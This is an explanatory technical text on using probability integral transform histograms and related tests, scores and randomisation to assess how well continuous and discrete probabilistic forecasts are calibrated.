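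The five values are still not independent. Each measurement's deviation from its forecast is 5/4 times its distance from the overall average, so the five deviations always add up to zero. If four measurements are above their forecasts, the fifth must be below its forecast. The PIT values therefore spread more evenly than independent draws would, and a standard test rejects uniformity too rarely. The opposite happens when questions share a cause.

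Tesso and Vehtari (2026) show in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* that the effect is general. The correlation between any two leave-one-out PIT values shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of cases n grows, but the combined effect remains large when the model has many effective parameters relative to n. They simulated data for 50 groups with 5 to 15 observations each, fitted a flexible model that could represent the truth, and repeated this 5,000 times for each setting. A 5% KS test on the leave-one-out PIT values should have rejected the model in 5% of the repetitions, but it did so in at most 0.2%, which means the test will also fail to reject many wrong models.

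Their alternative calculates a p-value for each PIT value, or for its rank among the others, then converts each p-value p to tan((0.5 − p)π) and averages the results. If p is uniform, the converted value follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that one or two extreme values dominate the average. Correlation among the other values then has little effect on the probability of a very large average, so the evaluator can judge such an average against the standard Cauchy distribution.

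The method has three versions. Two use the ordered PIT values or their ranks, and these still rejected too rarely when dependence was strong. The third, PIET-C, rejected the correct model between 4.7% and 5.2% of the time in every setting. Its p-value for a single case simplifies to 1 − v, where v is the folded PIT, so a large average comes mainly from outcomes far out in a forecast's tails. The method was much better than its competitors at detecting outcomes with heavier tails than the model allowed. When the outcomes had lighter tails than the model, the power of all three versions fell to zero. They are therefore suited to finding overconfidence, but passing them gives little assurance that the forecasts are not too wide.

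## What a flat PIT histogram does not show

Passing a test of uniformity is only weak evidence in favour of a forecaster, because the PIT histogram pools all cases, and wrong forecasts can produce the same histogram as right ones. Failing the test is still strong evidence against the forecaster.

### The unfocused forecaster

Gneiting and colleagues constructed an "unfocused" forecaster, whose forecasts are all wrong but whose PIT values are exactly uniform. Tomorrow's temperature has the distribution N(μ, 1), and the forecaster knows μ. The forecaster tosses a coin to set η to +1 or −1, then forecasts an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + η, 1). Half of each forecast's probability is therefore centred one degree too high or too low.

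The proof that the PIT is uniform is short. Measure temperatures relative to μ, and let Φ be the CDF of N(0, 1). When η = +1, the forecast CDF at x is ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)]. When η = −1, it is ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x + 1)], which is the same curve moved one degree to the left. So if the forecast's p-quantile is q when η = +1, it is q − 1 when η = −1. The PIT value is at most p exactly when the outcome is at or below the p-quantile, and the true probability of this is Φ(q) or Φ(q − 1), depending on the coin. Averaging over the coin gives

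P(PIT ≤ p) = ½[Φ(q) + Φ(q − 1)] = p.

The last step holds because the middle expression is the forecast CDF at q when η = +1, and q is the point where that CDF equals p.

The individual forecasts are substantially biased. The outcome falls below the forecast median 69% of the time when η = +1 and only 31% of the time when η = −1. The central 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes in both cases, but when η = +1, about 9% of outcomes fall below the interval and only 1% above it.

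The proof holds for a shift of any size. If the shift were ten degrees, the forecast would have two separate humps, one of them about ten degrees away from any likely outcome. The outcome would land in the lower hump on half the days and in the upper hump on the other half. The PIT values would fill the range from 0 to 0.5 on the first kind of day and from 0.5 to 1 on the second, and the pooled histogram would still be flat.

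Testing the PIT values for independence doesn't help either. Arnold and colleagues describe a sequential version in which each outcome is normal around the previous one and the forecaster adds a misplaced component in the same way. The PIT values are then independent as well as uniform, so no test that uses only PIT values, including their own e-value monitor, can detect the error. They cite a theorem showing that this cannot happen when the forecaster uses only the past outcomes of the series. The theorem doesn't cover forecasters who also use other information, such as the coin toss here, a weather model or a news report.

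Gneiting and colleagues admit that their forecasters are caricatures, but another of them, based on an example by the meteorologist Hamill, is a little closer to practice. A master forecaster assigns each task at random to one of three students. The first is half a degree too warm, the second is half a degree too cold, and the third is unbiased but states a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1. The resulting PIT isn't exactly uniform, but its CDF stays within 0.0032 of the diagonal. The critical value of a 5% KS test falls to that level only at about 180,000 cases.

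### Stronger forms of calibration

If uniform PIT values aren't enough, an evaluator can require a stronger form of calibration. Resin and colleagues set out how the main forms of calibration for real-valued outcomes relate to each other.

| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | Among cases given the same forecast, outcomes follow that forecast |
| Quantile calibration | For every p, among cases given the same p-quantile, a share p of outcomes falls at or below it |
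| Threshold calibration | For every y, among cases given the same probability of an outcome of at most y, that share of outcomes is at most y |
| Probabilistic calibration | PIT values are uniform over all cases together |
| Marginal calibration | For every y, the average stated probability of an outcome of at most y equals the share of such outcomes |

The wording for quantiles assumes continuous outcomes. Auto-calibration implies all the others, and threshold calibration implies marginal calibration. Gneiting and Resin (2021) prove in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* that quantile calibration implies probabilistic calibration if the forecast CDFs are continuous and strictly increasing over the same range of values. If the forecaster also chooses from a countable list of distributions, quantile and threshold calibration are equivalent. Without such conditions, a forecast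 can have quantile calibration but not probabilistic calibration, and Resin and colleagues give a discrete example.

Probabilistic and marginal calibration don't imply each other. The unfocused forecaster is probabilistically calibrated but not marginally calibrated. Suppose μ is drawn each day from N(0, 1). The temperatures then have a long-run variance of 2, but the average of the forecast distributions has a variance of 2.5. With enough days, an evaluator would see the difference by comparing that average with a histogram of the outcomes.

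Passing both checks still isn't enough, as a counterexample from Gneiting and Resin shows. To restate it in terms of parcels, suppose a system forecasts whether a delivery will take up to one day, one to two days, or two to three. It issues three different forecasts equally often, and both the forecast probability and the outcomes are spread evenly within each day.

| Stated probabilities (first, second, third day) | Actual frequencies |
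|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

Each column of percentages averages to a third, so marginal calibration holds. The PIT is also uniform. For example, 25% of PIT values are at or below 0.25 for the first forecast, 10% for the second and 40% for the third, which averages to 25%. Yet when the system gives a 50% chance of delivery on the second day, the parcel arrives that day 80% of the time.

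With only three distinct forecasts, an evaluator could find this error by sorting the cases by forecast. Real forecasters rarely issue the same distribution twice, so to check auto-calibration the evaluator has to group similar forecasts. This takes many cases because distributions can differ in many ways. Ten groups by stated mean and ten by stated spread make 100 combinations, so a thousand cases would leave an average of ten in each, even before grouping by skewness or a second peak. The problem largely disappears for a yes-or-no event, where the forecast is a single number, but for real-valued outcomes Resin and colleagues call auto-calibration "very difficult, if not impossible, to check".

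Quantile and threshold calibration are more practical because they condition on one number at a time, but they can still miss errors, though fewer. Gneiting and Resin construct two forecasts that coincide below some value and differ above it. Below that value, both forecasts have the same quantiles and probabilities, so their cases are grouped together and opposite errors can cancel.

### Errors that cancel between groups

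Suppose a system forecasts airport drive times, half of them for rush hour and half for the middle of the night. At rush hour, the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, but the system's predictive distributions have a standard deviation of 8. At night, the errors have a standard deviation of 5 minutes and the predictive distributions 6.5. With normal distributions and no bias, the 90% intervals cover 81% of the rush-hour drives and 97% of the night drives. Pooled coverage is 89%, and the five bars of the pooled histogram are 19%, 20%, 21%, 20% and 19%.

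A KS test on the folded PIT would need roughly 8,000 pooled cases to detect this, but only roughly 160 if it used the rush-hour drives alone.

Such close cancellation would usually be a coincidence, but recalibration can produce it by design. Kuleshov and co-authors' method learns one correction from the pooled PIT values and applies it to every forecast, so the pooled histogram is nearly flat on similar new data, whatever the separate groups' histograms look like. Resin and colleagues warn against relying on techniques that make forecasts appear calibrated in one sense when they may be far from auto-calibration. A flat histogram is therefore much weaker evidence of calibration if developers have corrected the system in this way.

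Plotting and testing the PIT values within groups can reveal errors that cancel in the pooled histogram. The evaluator should choose the groups in advance, because every extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. The groups must also not depend on the outcomes. For example, drives that took more than an hour will have high PIT values even if every forecast was perfect. Suitable groupings include time of day, type of question, calendar period and forecast horizon. Evaluators of time series models have measured errors cancelling across forecast horizons.

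A forecaster can be auto-calibrated and still fail within groups. For example, a forecaster who doesn't know the time of day could forecast every drive with the correct distribution for all drives together. Their PIT values would then tend towards 1 at rush hour and towards 0 at night. This failure shows that the forecasts leave out relevant information, which matters to anyone driving at rush hour, but it doesn't show that the forecaster misjudged what they knew.

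This ambiguity disappears when the groups depend only on the forecasts. If a forecaster is auto-calibrated, the PIT is uniform among the forecasts with a high median, among those with a small spread, and in any other group defined by the forecasts alone. The unfocused forecaster fails such a check. If μ is again drawn from N(0, 1), a stated median of 2 means that either μ = 1.5 and the coin added a component above it, or μ = 2.5 and the coin added one below. The first case is about seven times as common because 1.5 is closer to μ's mean of 0. About 65% of the outcomes on these days therefore fall below 2, and the median outcome is 1.6. When the stated median is −2, about 65% of the outcomes fall above it.

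Gneiting and Resin turn this check into a reliability diagram, which plots the actual quantile of the outcomes against the stated quantile. Points off the diagonal show miscalibration. They avoid choosing bins arbitrarily by assuming that the actual quantile never falls as the stated one rises. Their algorithm sorts the cases by stated quantile and starts with each case as its own group. Wherever a group's actual quantile is higher than the next group's, it merges the two and recalculates, until no such pair remains. Each diagram covers only one quantile level, so a thorough check needs several.

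### Misfit in the tails

Someone who will miss a flight if the drive takes more than 65 minutes cares mostly about the upper tail of the forecast. Few PIT values fall in the tail, so an error there barely changes the whole histogram. Suppose the threshold is at the forecast's 95% quantile in each of 1,000 cases, and 50 outcomes exceed it, the number expected under calibration. But 25 of those 50 are above the 99.5% quantile, where only five would be expected. A histogram with 20 bars still looks flat, because its last bar covers everything above the 95% quantile and has the right height. The KS test is weak in the tails and doesn't detect the error either.

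A PIT restricted to the exceedances exposes the error. For each outcome Y above a threshold t, the excess PIT is

(F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

The excess PIT is the share of the forecast's probability above t that lies at or below the outcome. For the forecast N(50, 10²), a threshold t of 65 minutes and a drive of 75 minutes, F(75) is 0.994 and F(65) is 0.933, so the excess PIT is about 0.91. Dividing by 1 − F(t) matters because the ordinary PIT values of exceedances are high for any forecaster. If outcomes follow the forecasts, the excess PIT is uniform, because the earlier theorem also applies to the part of the distribution above t. In the example with 50 exceedances, the CDF of the excess PIT is 0.4 below the diagonal at 0.9, about twice the critical value for 50 cases.

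Uniform excess PIT values show only that the forecaster is right about how far outcomes go beyond the threshold. The evaluator also needs to check how often outcomes exceed it, by comparing the share of exceedances with the average stated probability. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) combines the two checks in a theory of what happens as the threshold approaches the upper end of the distribution. It shows that an unfocused forecaster can have exactly uniform PIT values and still lack tail calibration. In the normal version, if μ is 0 every day, the average forecast probability of a temperature above 3 is 0.64%, nearly five times the true 0.13%. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) notes that neither tail calibration nor ordinary calibration implies the other.

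Shahroudi and Kull (2026), in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, simulated two equally common groups of forecasts with correct rates of exceedance but opposite errors in the shape of the distribution. The errors cancelled in the pooled PIT, so recalibration on the pooled values could not correct them. After this recalibration, the tail error (the average gap between the observed and ideal curves for exceedances) was 6.48 percentage points. A method that corrected the rate of exceedance and the excess PIT separately reduced it to 3.58.

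They also trained small neural networks on eight standard datasets and set the threshold at the 90% quantile of the training outcomes. Pooled recalibration cut the average error in the overall PIT from 4.8 to 3.5 points, but the tail error fell only from 17.4 to 16.5. The separate correction brought the tail error down to 13.6 and left the overall error at 4.6. Part of the tail error is noise, because the smallest test sets contain only a few exceedances. The main limitation of any tail check is that it discards most of the cases, so the evaluator has to set the threshold low enough to leave a usable number.

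### Sharpness

A forecaster can satisfy every requirement so far and still be of little use. In the temperature example, someone who knows nothing about μ can state the long-run distribution, N(0, 2), every day. The forecast never changes, and outcomes across all days follow it, so the forecaster is auto-calibrated. But the 90% interval is 4.65 degrees wide, compared with 3.29 for a forecaster who states N(μ, 1).

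The difference is in sharpness, which depends only on the forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues propose that forecasters maximise sharpness subject to calibration. The calibration condition is essential because anyone can make forecasts sharper by understating their uncertainty.

Schmidt, Malz and colleagues (2020) deliberately tested an uninformative forecaster of this kind in *Evaluation of probabilistic photometric redshift estimation approaches*. They compared twelve methods for estimating galaxies' redshifts, which indicate their distances, from their brightness in six colour bands. The data were simulated, with 44,404 galaxies for training and 399,356 for testing. One method, trainZ, ignored the brightness measurements and gave every test galaxy the same forecast, the distribution of redshifts in the training set.

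Schmidt and colleagues describe trainZ as pathological and say that no real survey would use it. But they expected it to do as well as possible on measures of the whole collection, including the PIT, because the training and test galaxies came from the same population. They used resampled trainZ forecasts to show how much the PIT values of the other methods might vary by chance. Seven of the eleven other methods had PIT distributions that revealed bias, so an evaluator who ranked the methods by PIT uniformity alone would have preferred trainZ to methods that used data on the individual galaxies. The success of trainZ depends on a representative training set. If the test galaxies had been more distant on average than the training galaxies, its histogram would have sloped.

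### Scores that reward both calibration and sharpness

A proper scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty that is lowest on average when the forecaster states the true distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is a common one for numerical outcomes. For a forecast F and an outcome y, it is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx,

where 1[x ≥ y] is 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. That step is the CDF of a forecaster who knew the answer, so the score measures how far F is from perfect foresight. It is in the units of the outcome, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error. After a drive of 58 minutes, the forecast N(50, 10²) scores 4.8 minutes and the vaguer N(50, 20²) scores 5.9.

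If the true distribution is G, the expected CRPS of a forecast F is ∫ G(1 − G) dx + ∫ (F − G)² dx. The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when F equals G. The CRPS can therefore distinguish between forecasters that the PIT cannot. The table gives long-run values for the four temperature forecasters, all with flat or nearly flat PIT histograms, when μ is drawn from N(0, 1).

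| Forecaster | Average width of 90% interval | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| States N(μ, 1) | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's three students | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Always states N(0, 2) | 4.65 | 0.80 |

The unfocused forecaster does better than the long-run one, although only the long-run one is auto-calibrated. Here, knowing μ improves the unfocused forecaster's predictions more than the misplaced component worsens them.

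When the forecast is a single interval, the interval score serves a similar purpose. For a central interval at level 1 − α, the penalty is the width of the interval plus, if the outcome falls outside, 2/α times the distance by which it missed. At 90% the multiplier is 20. An interval from 34 to 66 minutes scores 32 if the drive takes 58 minutes and 32 + 20 × 9 = 212 if it takes 75. With this multiplier, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the interval they actually believe. Raising the upper end by a minute always adds one point for width and removes up to 20 when the drive takes longer, so it lowers the expected score only while more than one drive in 20 exceeds the upper end.

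A score can't replace the PIT because it depends on both calibration and how predictable the outcomes are. An average CRPS of 0.80 is the best possible for a forecaster who doesn't know μ, but poor for one who does. Gneiting and Resin separate these effects by writing an average score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts, once corrected, distinguish between cases, and uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast. For the squared error of the forecast mean, this gives 0 − 0 + 2 for the long-run forecaster and about 0.05 − 0.80 + 2 for the unfocused one.

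Calibration can also improve while the score gets worse. When Shahroudi and Kull trained networks with an added penalty for tail miscalibration, the average tail error fell from 17.4 to 15.0 points, but the CRPS got about 6% worse.

### Why the PIT is still worth checking

The PIT is useful because a clearly uneven histogram reveals a fault that lack of information can't explain. Gneiting and Ranjan show that if a forecast is the correct distribution of the outcome given some body of information, however small, its PIT is uniform. Even a forecaster who knew only the long-run distribution would pass by issuing it every time. The unfocused forecaster's distributions aren't correct given any body of information either, but its histogram is flat, so finding the fault takes a different check.

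The test is also easy to run. It needs one number per case, and the evaluator doesn't have to estimate the true distribution, group similar forecasts or know how hard the questions were. A few hundred cases are enough to find the overconfidence typical of uncorrected systems. The histogram's shape then suggests whether to look for bias or a wrong spread, which an average CRPS doesn't indicate.

Some users only need forecasts to be calibrated over the whole collection. For example, a taxi firm that promises to get 95% of its passengers to the airport on time can rely on forecasts with uniform PIT values if future trips resemble the ones it checked.

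## Why discrete outcomes and ties break the uniform benchmark

An uneven PIT histogram is evidence against a forecaster only if calibrated forecasts would have given an even one. The PIT theorem guarantees that they would if the forecast CDFs are continuous. But many forecasting questions have discrete answers, such as whether a flight will be delayed or how many power cuts a town will have next month. The forecast CDF then jumps at each possible answer, so the values of F(Y) are not uniform even if every forecast is correct.

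Suppose a system gives a flight a 30% chance of delay, which is the true chance. If Y is 1 for a delay and 0 otherwise, the predictive CDF has F(0) = 0.7 and F(1) = 1, so F(Y) is 0.7 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3. Its mean is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.79, whereas a uniform variable has a mean of 0.5. F(Y) is never below 0.7, so a KS test at the 5% level always rejects calibration with four or more such flights.

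The direction of the apparent bias depends on how the evaluator codes the outcome. PIT values near 1 normally mean that outcomes are higher than forecast, so with "yes" coded as 1, an evaluator might conclude that the system underestimates delays. If the evaluator had instead coded "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1, F(Y) would be 0.3 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. The mean would again be 0.79, but the same reasoning would suggest that the system overestimates delays.

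The values are too high because F(Y) includes all the probability of the outcome itself. To find the size of the effect, write p(y) for the probability of the value y, and M(y) for the midpoint of the jump, ½[F(y−) + F(y)]. F(Y) is then M(Y) + p(Y)/2. Since p(y) = F(y) − F(y−), the mean of the midpoint under a correct forecast is

Σ p(y)M(y) = ½ Σ [F(y)² − F(y−)²] = ½.

The sum is 1 because neighbouring terms cancel, leaving only 1² − 0². *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values* (2026) uses the same cancellation to show that p-values built from midpoints average one half. Adding the mean of p(Y)/2 gives

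mean of F(Y) = ½ + ½ Σ p(y)².

For the flight, this is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.79. The excess over 0.5 shrinks as the probability spreads over more values. Under a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, the mean of F(Y) is 0.65 if the expected count is 1 and 0.51 if it is 100.

Using the midpoint corrects the mean but doesn't make the values uniform. For the flight, M(Y) can only be 0.35 or 0.85. *Quantile Based Variable Mining* (2011) traces the midpoint to work by Parzen in 1989.

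Statistical software doesn't always warn users about this. In *Worst LOO-PIT plots ever. PP Checks great*, a thread on the Stan forum, a user fitted count models that allowed for extra zeros. Data simulated from the models looked much like the real data, but the leave-one-out PIT plots looked terrible. A reply confirmed that the plots were not valid for such models.

### Why prediction intervals cover too much

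Discreteness also raises the coverage of central intervals above their nominal level, even when the forecast is correct. Suppose the number of power cuts next month has a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, and the system forecasts exactly that. The 5% quantile is 0, because F(0) is 0.368, and the 95% quantile is 3, because F(2) is 0.920 and F(3) is 0.981. The central 90% interval therefore runs from 0 to 3 and contains 98.1% of outcomes.

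| Nominal level | Central interval | Coverage of a correct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 to 2 | 92.0% |
| 80% | 0 to 2 | 92.0% |
| 90% | 0 to 3 | 98.1% |
| 95% | 0 to 3 | 98.1% |
| 99% | 0 to 4 | 99.6% |

The coverage is never below nominal because of how quantiles are defined. The lower end of a central interval at level 1 − α is the smallest value at which F reaches α/2, so the probability of an outcome strictly below it is at most α/2. At the upper end, F is at least 1 − α/2, so the probability of an outcome strictly above it is also at most α/2. The total probability of an outcome outside the interval is then at most α. Resin and colleagues prove that both inequalities hold over a collection of varying forecasts if the forecasts are probabilistically calibrated. A calibrated forecaster's intervals therefore have at least their nominal coverage, with equality guaranteed only for continuous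 forecasts.

This assumes closed intervals, which include their endpoints. An evaluator who counted only outcomes strictly between 0 and 3 would find 55% coverage for the same forecasts.

No choice of endpoints can fix the problem in general, because the interval must include or exclude each count entirely. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) notes that exact coverage may be impossible for a discrete outcome. *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series* (2025) drops the usual criterion for valid intervals and instead estimates the probability that the outcome falls in each of the sets of possible values it considers.

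When outcomes are discrete, coverage above nominal thus doesn't indicate excessive caution, and coverage equal to nominal can hide a serious error. If the true mean were 1.75 power cuts a month and the system kept forecasting a mean of 1, its 90% intervals would still run from 0 to 3 and would contain 90% of outcomes. An evaluator who compared this figure with the nominal level would find nothing wrong. The fairer comparison is with 98.1%, the probability the forecast gives to values from 0 to 3. One-sided tests that reject only when too few outcomes fall inside the intervals still have a false-alarm rate no higher than intended, but they miss many overconfident forecasters.

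The problem shrinks as counts get larger. A correct Poisson forecast with a mean of 100 has a central 90% interval from 84 to 117, which covers about 91% of outcomes.

### Randomising within the PIT interval

When the forecast CDF jumps at the outcome y, the PIT interval runs from F(y−) to F(y), and its length is p(y). For the power cuts, the PIT interval is 0 to 0.368 for the outcome 0, 0.368 to 0.736 for the outcome 1, and 0.736 to 0.920 for the outcome 2. The intervals for all possible outcomes cover the range from 0 to 1 without gaps or overlaps. If the forecast is correct, each outcome occurs with probability equal to the length of its interval.

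The randomised PIT, Z = F(Y−) + U · (F(Y) − F(Y−)), therefore recovers a uniform variable by picking a random point between F(Y−) and F(Y). If there are two power cuts in the month and the random number U is 0.25, Z is 0.736 + 0.25 × 0.184 = 0.782.

To prove that Z is uniform when the forecast is correct, take any number u between 0 and 1 and let y be the outcome whose PIT interval contains it. Z is at most u in two cases. Either the outcome is below y, which has probability F(y−), or the outcome is y and U is at most (u − F(y−))/p(y). Adding the two probabilities gives

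P(Z ≤ u) = F(y−) + p(y) · (u − F(y−))/p(y) = u.

As in the continuous theorem, the distribution can change from one case to the next.

Kheifets and Velasco (2018), in *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models*, describe the randomised PIT as the ordinary PIT of a "jittered" outcome, meaning one with random noise added. For example, the evaluator replaces a count of 2 with a random point between 1 and 2, and spreads the forecast's probability for 2 over that interval in the same way. This makes the forecast CDF continuous, so the original theorem applies.

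The idea has several names. *Graphical evaluation methodology*, part of the documentation for the R package topmodels, lists Smith's forecast distribution transformed residuals of 1985, Dunn and Smyth's randomised quantile residuals of 1996 and Brockwell's universal residuals of 2007. Dunn and Smyth's version converts Z to the scale of a standard normal distribution, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.977 becomes 2. *Count-Model Validation and Vector NSI Inference with Public CONUS+ Reactor Spectra* (2026) warns that a residual on this scale isn't necessarily the number of standard deviations between the count and its expected value. In the power cut example, a count of 3 is exactly two standard deviations above the mean, but its residual can be anything from 1.4 to 2.1.

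Randomisation can also restore exact coverage. *Bayesian Multiresolution Modeling Of Georeferenced Data* (Paige, 2020) uses intervals whose endpoints count as inside only with a certain probability. For the power cuts, a 90% interval would exclude the value 0 with probability 0.05/0.368, or about 14%, and the value 3 with probability of about 51%, so that each tail holds exactly 5%. The randomised PIT, Z, has the same 14% probability of falling below 0.05 after a month with no power cuts, and the same 51% probability of falling above 0.95 after a month with three. The randomised interval therefore contains the outcome exactly when Z lies between 0.05 and 0.95.

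Some published versions of the formula have the wrong first term, so it is worth checking before programming it. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula for counts as P(y) + v · (P(y) − P(y − 1)), where P is the forecast CDF and v is the random number. The first term should be P(y − 1). With a 30% forecast of delay, the printed formula gives values between 0.7 and 1.4 for a flight that leaves on time. If the 30% forecasts are correct, the values average 1.08, although a PIT cannot exceed 1. The same formula appears in *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* (Funk, Camacho and colleagues, 2019) and, as of August 2025, on the help page for the package's PIT function, *pit_histogram_sample*.

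The package's code, in *R/metrics-sample.R*, correctly starts from P(y − 1), so the misprint affects only people who copy the formula. But the code's randomised option has a different weakness, at least in the April 2025 version, because it draws one random number per replicate (one complete set of randomised values) and applies it to every case. With a single replicate, all the flights that had a 30% forecast and left on time would get the same PIT value. Users of that option therefore need many replicates, while the default method uses no random numbers.

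### How much of the randomised PIT is noise

Two analysts with the same forecasts and outcomes will get different randomised PIT values, and they may reach different conclusions. *Assessment of Regression Models with Discrete Outcomes Using Quasi-Empirical Residual Distribution Functions* (2019) shows this for 100 simulated Poisson counts with a small mean, where two sets of random numbers led to quite different conclusions. Fixing the random seed in advance makes the values reproducible and stops anyone from redrawing until the histogram looks good, but the conclusion still depends on an arbitrary seed.

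The share of noise can be calculated exactly. Write the randomised PIT as

Z = M(Y) + (U − ½) · p(Y).

The first term depends on the outcome, and the second is noise. Given the outcome y, the noise is uniform over an interval of length p(y), so its variance is p(y)²/12. If the forecast is correct, this variance averages Σ p(y)³/12 over the outcomes. Z is then uniform with total variance 1/12, so the noise accounts for a fraction Σ p(y)³ of the total.

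| Correct forecast | Share of the PIT's variance that is noise |
|---|---|
| Poisson count, mean 100 | 0.1% |
| Poisson count, mean 1 | 11% |
| Yes/no event, 50% | 25% |
| Yes/no event, 30% | 37% |
| Poisson count, mean 0.1 | 74% |
| Yes/no event, 5% | 86% |
| Yes/no event, 1% | 97% |

Cubing the probabilities makes the largest one dominate. If one value has a probability of 0.95, the noise share is about 86%, no matter how the remaining 5% is divided among the other values.

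Discreteness did little harm when Funk and colleagues checked weekly forecasts of Ebola cases in Sierra Leone. They repeated the randomisation ten times and averaged the p-values of a uniformity test. The p-values barely changed between repetitions, with a standard deviation of at most 0.003. Their best model's one-week forecasts had a typical spread of about 90 cases, so no single count had much probability and the PIT intervals were short.

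For rare events, most of the histogram shows only noise. Suppose a system gives each of 200 machines a 5% chance of failure, and 20 fail instead of the expected ten. If the forecasts were calibrated, 20 or more failures would occur about three times in a thousand, so the count alone is strong evidence that the forecasts are too low. In a 20-bar histogram of the randomised PIT, all the failures fall in the last bar and the other 180 cases are spread at random over the remaining 19. The chi-square statistic averages about 28, below its critical value of 30.1, because that value allows for chance variation in all 20 bars. A KS test does no better, since the gap between the empirical CDF and the diagonal at 0.95 is 0.05, about half the critical value for 200 cases.

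Counts that are mostly zero have the same problem. A simulation posted on GitHub in 2020 generated 500 counts meant to resemble car crash counts and used the true distributions as forecasts. About 84% of the counts were zero. The plain values of F(Y) were far from uniform, while the randomised values looked fairly even. However, when the count is zero, the randomised PIT is just U times the stated probability of zero. Below the smallest stated probability of zero, the histogram is therefore flat apart from random variation, whatever the outcomes were. The height of that part still shows whether zeros were as common as forecast, but its flatness comes from the random draws of U and is not evidence for the model.

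Kheifets and Velasco found that randomising the PIT made a large difference to test results in real data. They tested models of the US Federal Reserve's monthly interest rate changes from 1990 to 2006, sorted into four categories. The models included inflation and measures of economic activity but not the previous month's decision. A test on pairs of consecutive months, using the randomised PIT, gave p-values between 0.17 and 0.50 for four versions of the model, so it rejected none of them. An equivalent test without random numbers gave 0.001 for all four. These rejections are believable because when Kheifets and Velasco added the previous decision to the models, its estimated effect was about six to seven standard errors from zero.

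Repeating the randomisation reduces the noise. Kheifets and Velasco show that averaging the empirical CDF over M independent sets of random numbers leaves 1/M of the extra variance. In the interest rate example, averaging over 25 sets brought all four p-values down to 0.002 or less. But an averaged CDF varies less than the empirical CDF of independent uniform values, so the usual critical values are too large. Kheifets and Velasco simulated new data from the fitted model to get suitable ones. In the limit of many repetitions the randomness disappears, and that limit can be calculated directly.

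### Outcomes that are partly discrete

Some quantities have a continuous range of values plus one or more individual values with positive probability. Daily rainfall is the standard example, because many days have exactly none. The forecast CDF for daily rainfall jumps at zero and rises smoothly above it.

Suppose a system gives a 60% chance of no rain tomorrow and, if it rains, an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 millimetres. For any amount y of zero or more,

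F(y) = 0.6 + 0.4 · (1 − e^(−y/5)).

If 8 millimetres fall, the PIT value is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.798, or about 0.92, with no randomisation. If the day is dry, the PIT interval runs from 0 to 0.6, and the evaluator draws a random point from it. R Documentation's *pit {isodistrreg}*, the help page for another PIT function, recommends randomising at jumps in the CDF and gives zero rainfall as its example.

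Without randomisation, every dry day with this forecast would have a PIT value of exactly 0.6, and no day with that forecast could have a lower value. If the stated chance of a dry day varied from forecast to forecast, the spike at 0.6 would widen into a broad hump. An evaluator could easily mistake this hump for a sign that the forecasts were biased or had the wrong spread.

The earlier formulas still hold if the sums include only the values with positive probability. The mean of the plain F(Y) is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.68, and noise, all of it from dry days, makes up 0.6³, or about 22%, of the randomised PIT's variance. An evaluator checking the forecast amounts can therefore avoid random numbers by using only the wet days, with the excess PIT for a threshold of zero. The excess PIT for the day with 8 millimetres is 0.80. The chance of a dry day is then a separate yes/no forecast.

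Ties can also occur in forecasts of continuous quantities, for example when a forecast consists of samples and several of them equal the outcome.

### Why errors can't cancel for yes/no outcomes

For continuous outcomes, but not for yes/no outcomes, a PIT histogram can be flat even when every forecast is wrong, as the example of the unfocused forecaster showed. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that if the randomised PIT is uniform over a collection of yes/no forecasts, the forecaster is auto-calibrated, meaning that the event happens in a share x of the cases given probability x. The converse also holds, so probabilistic calibration and auto-calibration are equivalent for these outcomes.

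The reason is that each stated probability leaves a mark at its own place in the histogram. Suppose the system states a probability x and the event actually happens in a share q of those cases. With "no" coded as 0, F(0) is 1 − x. Every "no" gives a PIT value spread evenly between 0 and 1 − x, and every "yes" gives one spread evenly between 1 − x and 1. The density of the PIT for these cases is therefore (1 − q)/(1 − x) on the left and q/x on the right. It has a single step at 1 − x, of height

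q/x − (1 − q)/(1 − x) = (q − x)/(x(1 − x)).

The step vanishes only if q = x. Cases with a different stated probability have their step at a different point, so adding them to the pool can't remove this step. If the pooled density is flat, then every stated probability must be right.

The argument still works if stated probabilities vary continuously, although no single one then has a visible step. The change in the pooled density between two points is the sum of the small steps between them, weighted by how often the forecaster states each probability. If the PIT is uniform, this sum is zero for every pair of points, which is possible only if q equals x for almost all forecasts.

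For example, suppose a system gives an event a 30% probability in half its cases and 60% in the other half, but the event happens in 40% and 50% of them, respectively. The average stated probability and the overall frequency are both 45%, so comparing them would not reveal the errors. But the density of the pooled PIT is 1.05 from 0 to 0.4, 0.85 from 0.4 to 0.7 and 1.08 from 0.7 to 1. The error in the 60% forecasts causes the drop at 0.4, and the error in the 30% forecasts causes the rise at 0.7.

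The equivalence fails with as few as three possible outcomes, because two different forecasts can then have a step at the same point. Gneiting and Ranjan give a counterexample with two forecasts, each issued half the time, for an outcome of 0, 1 or 2.

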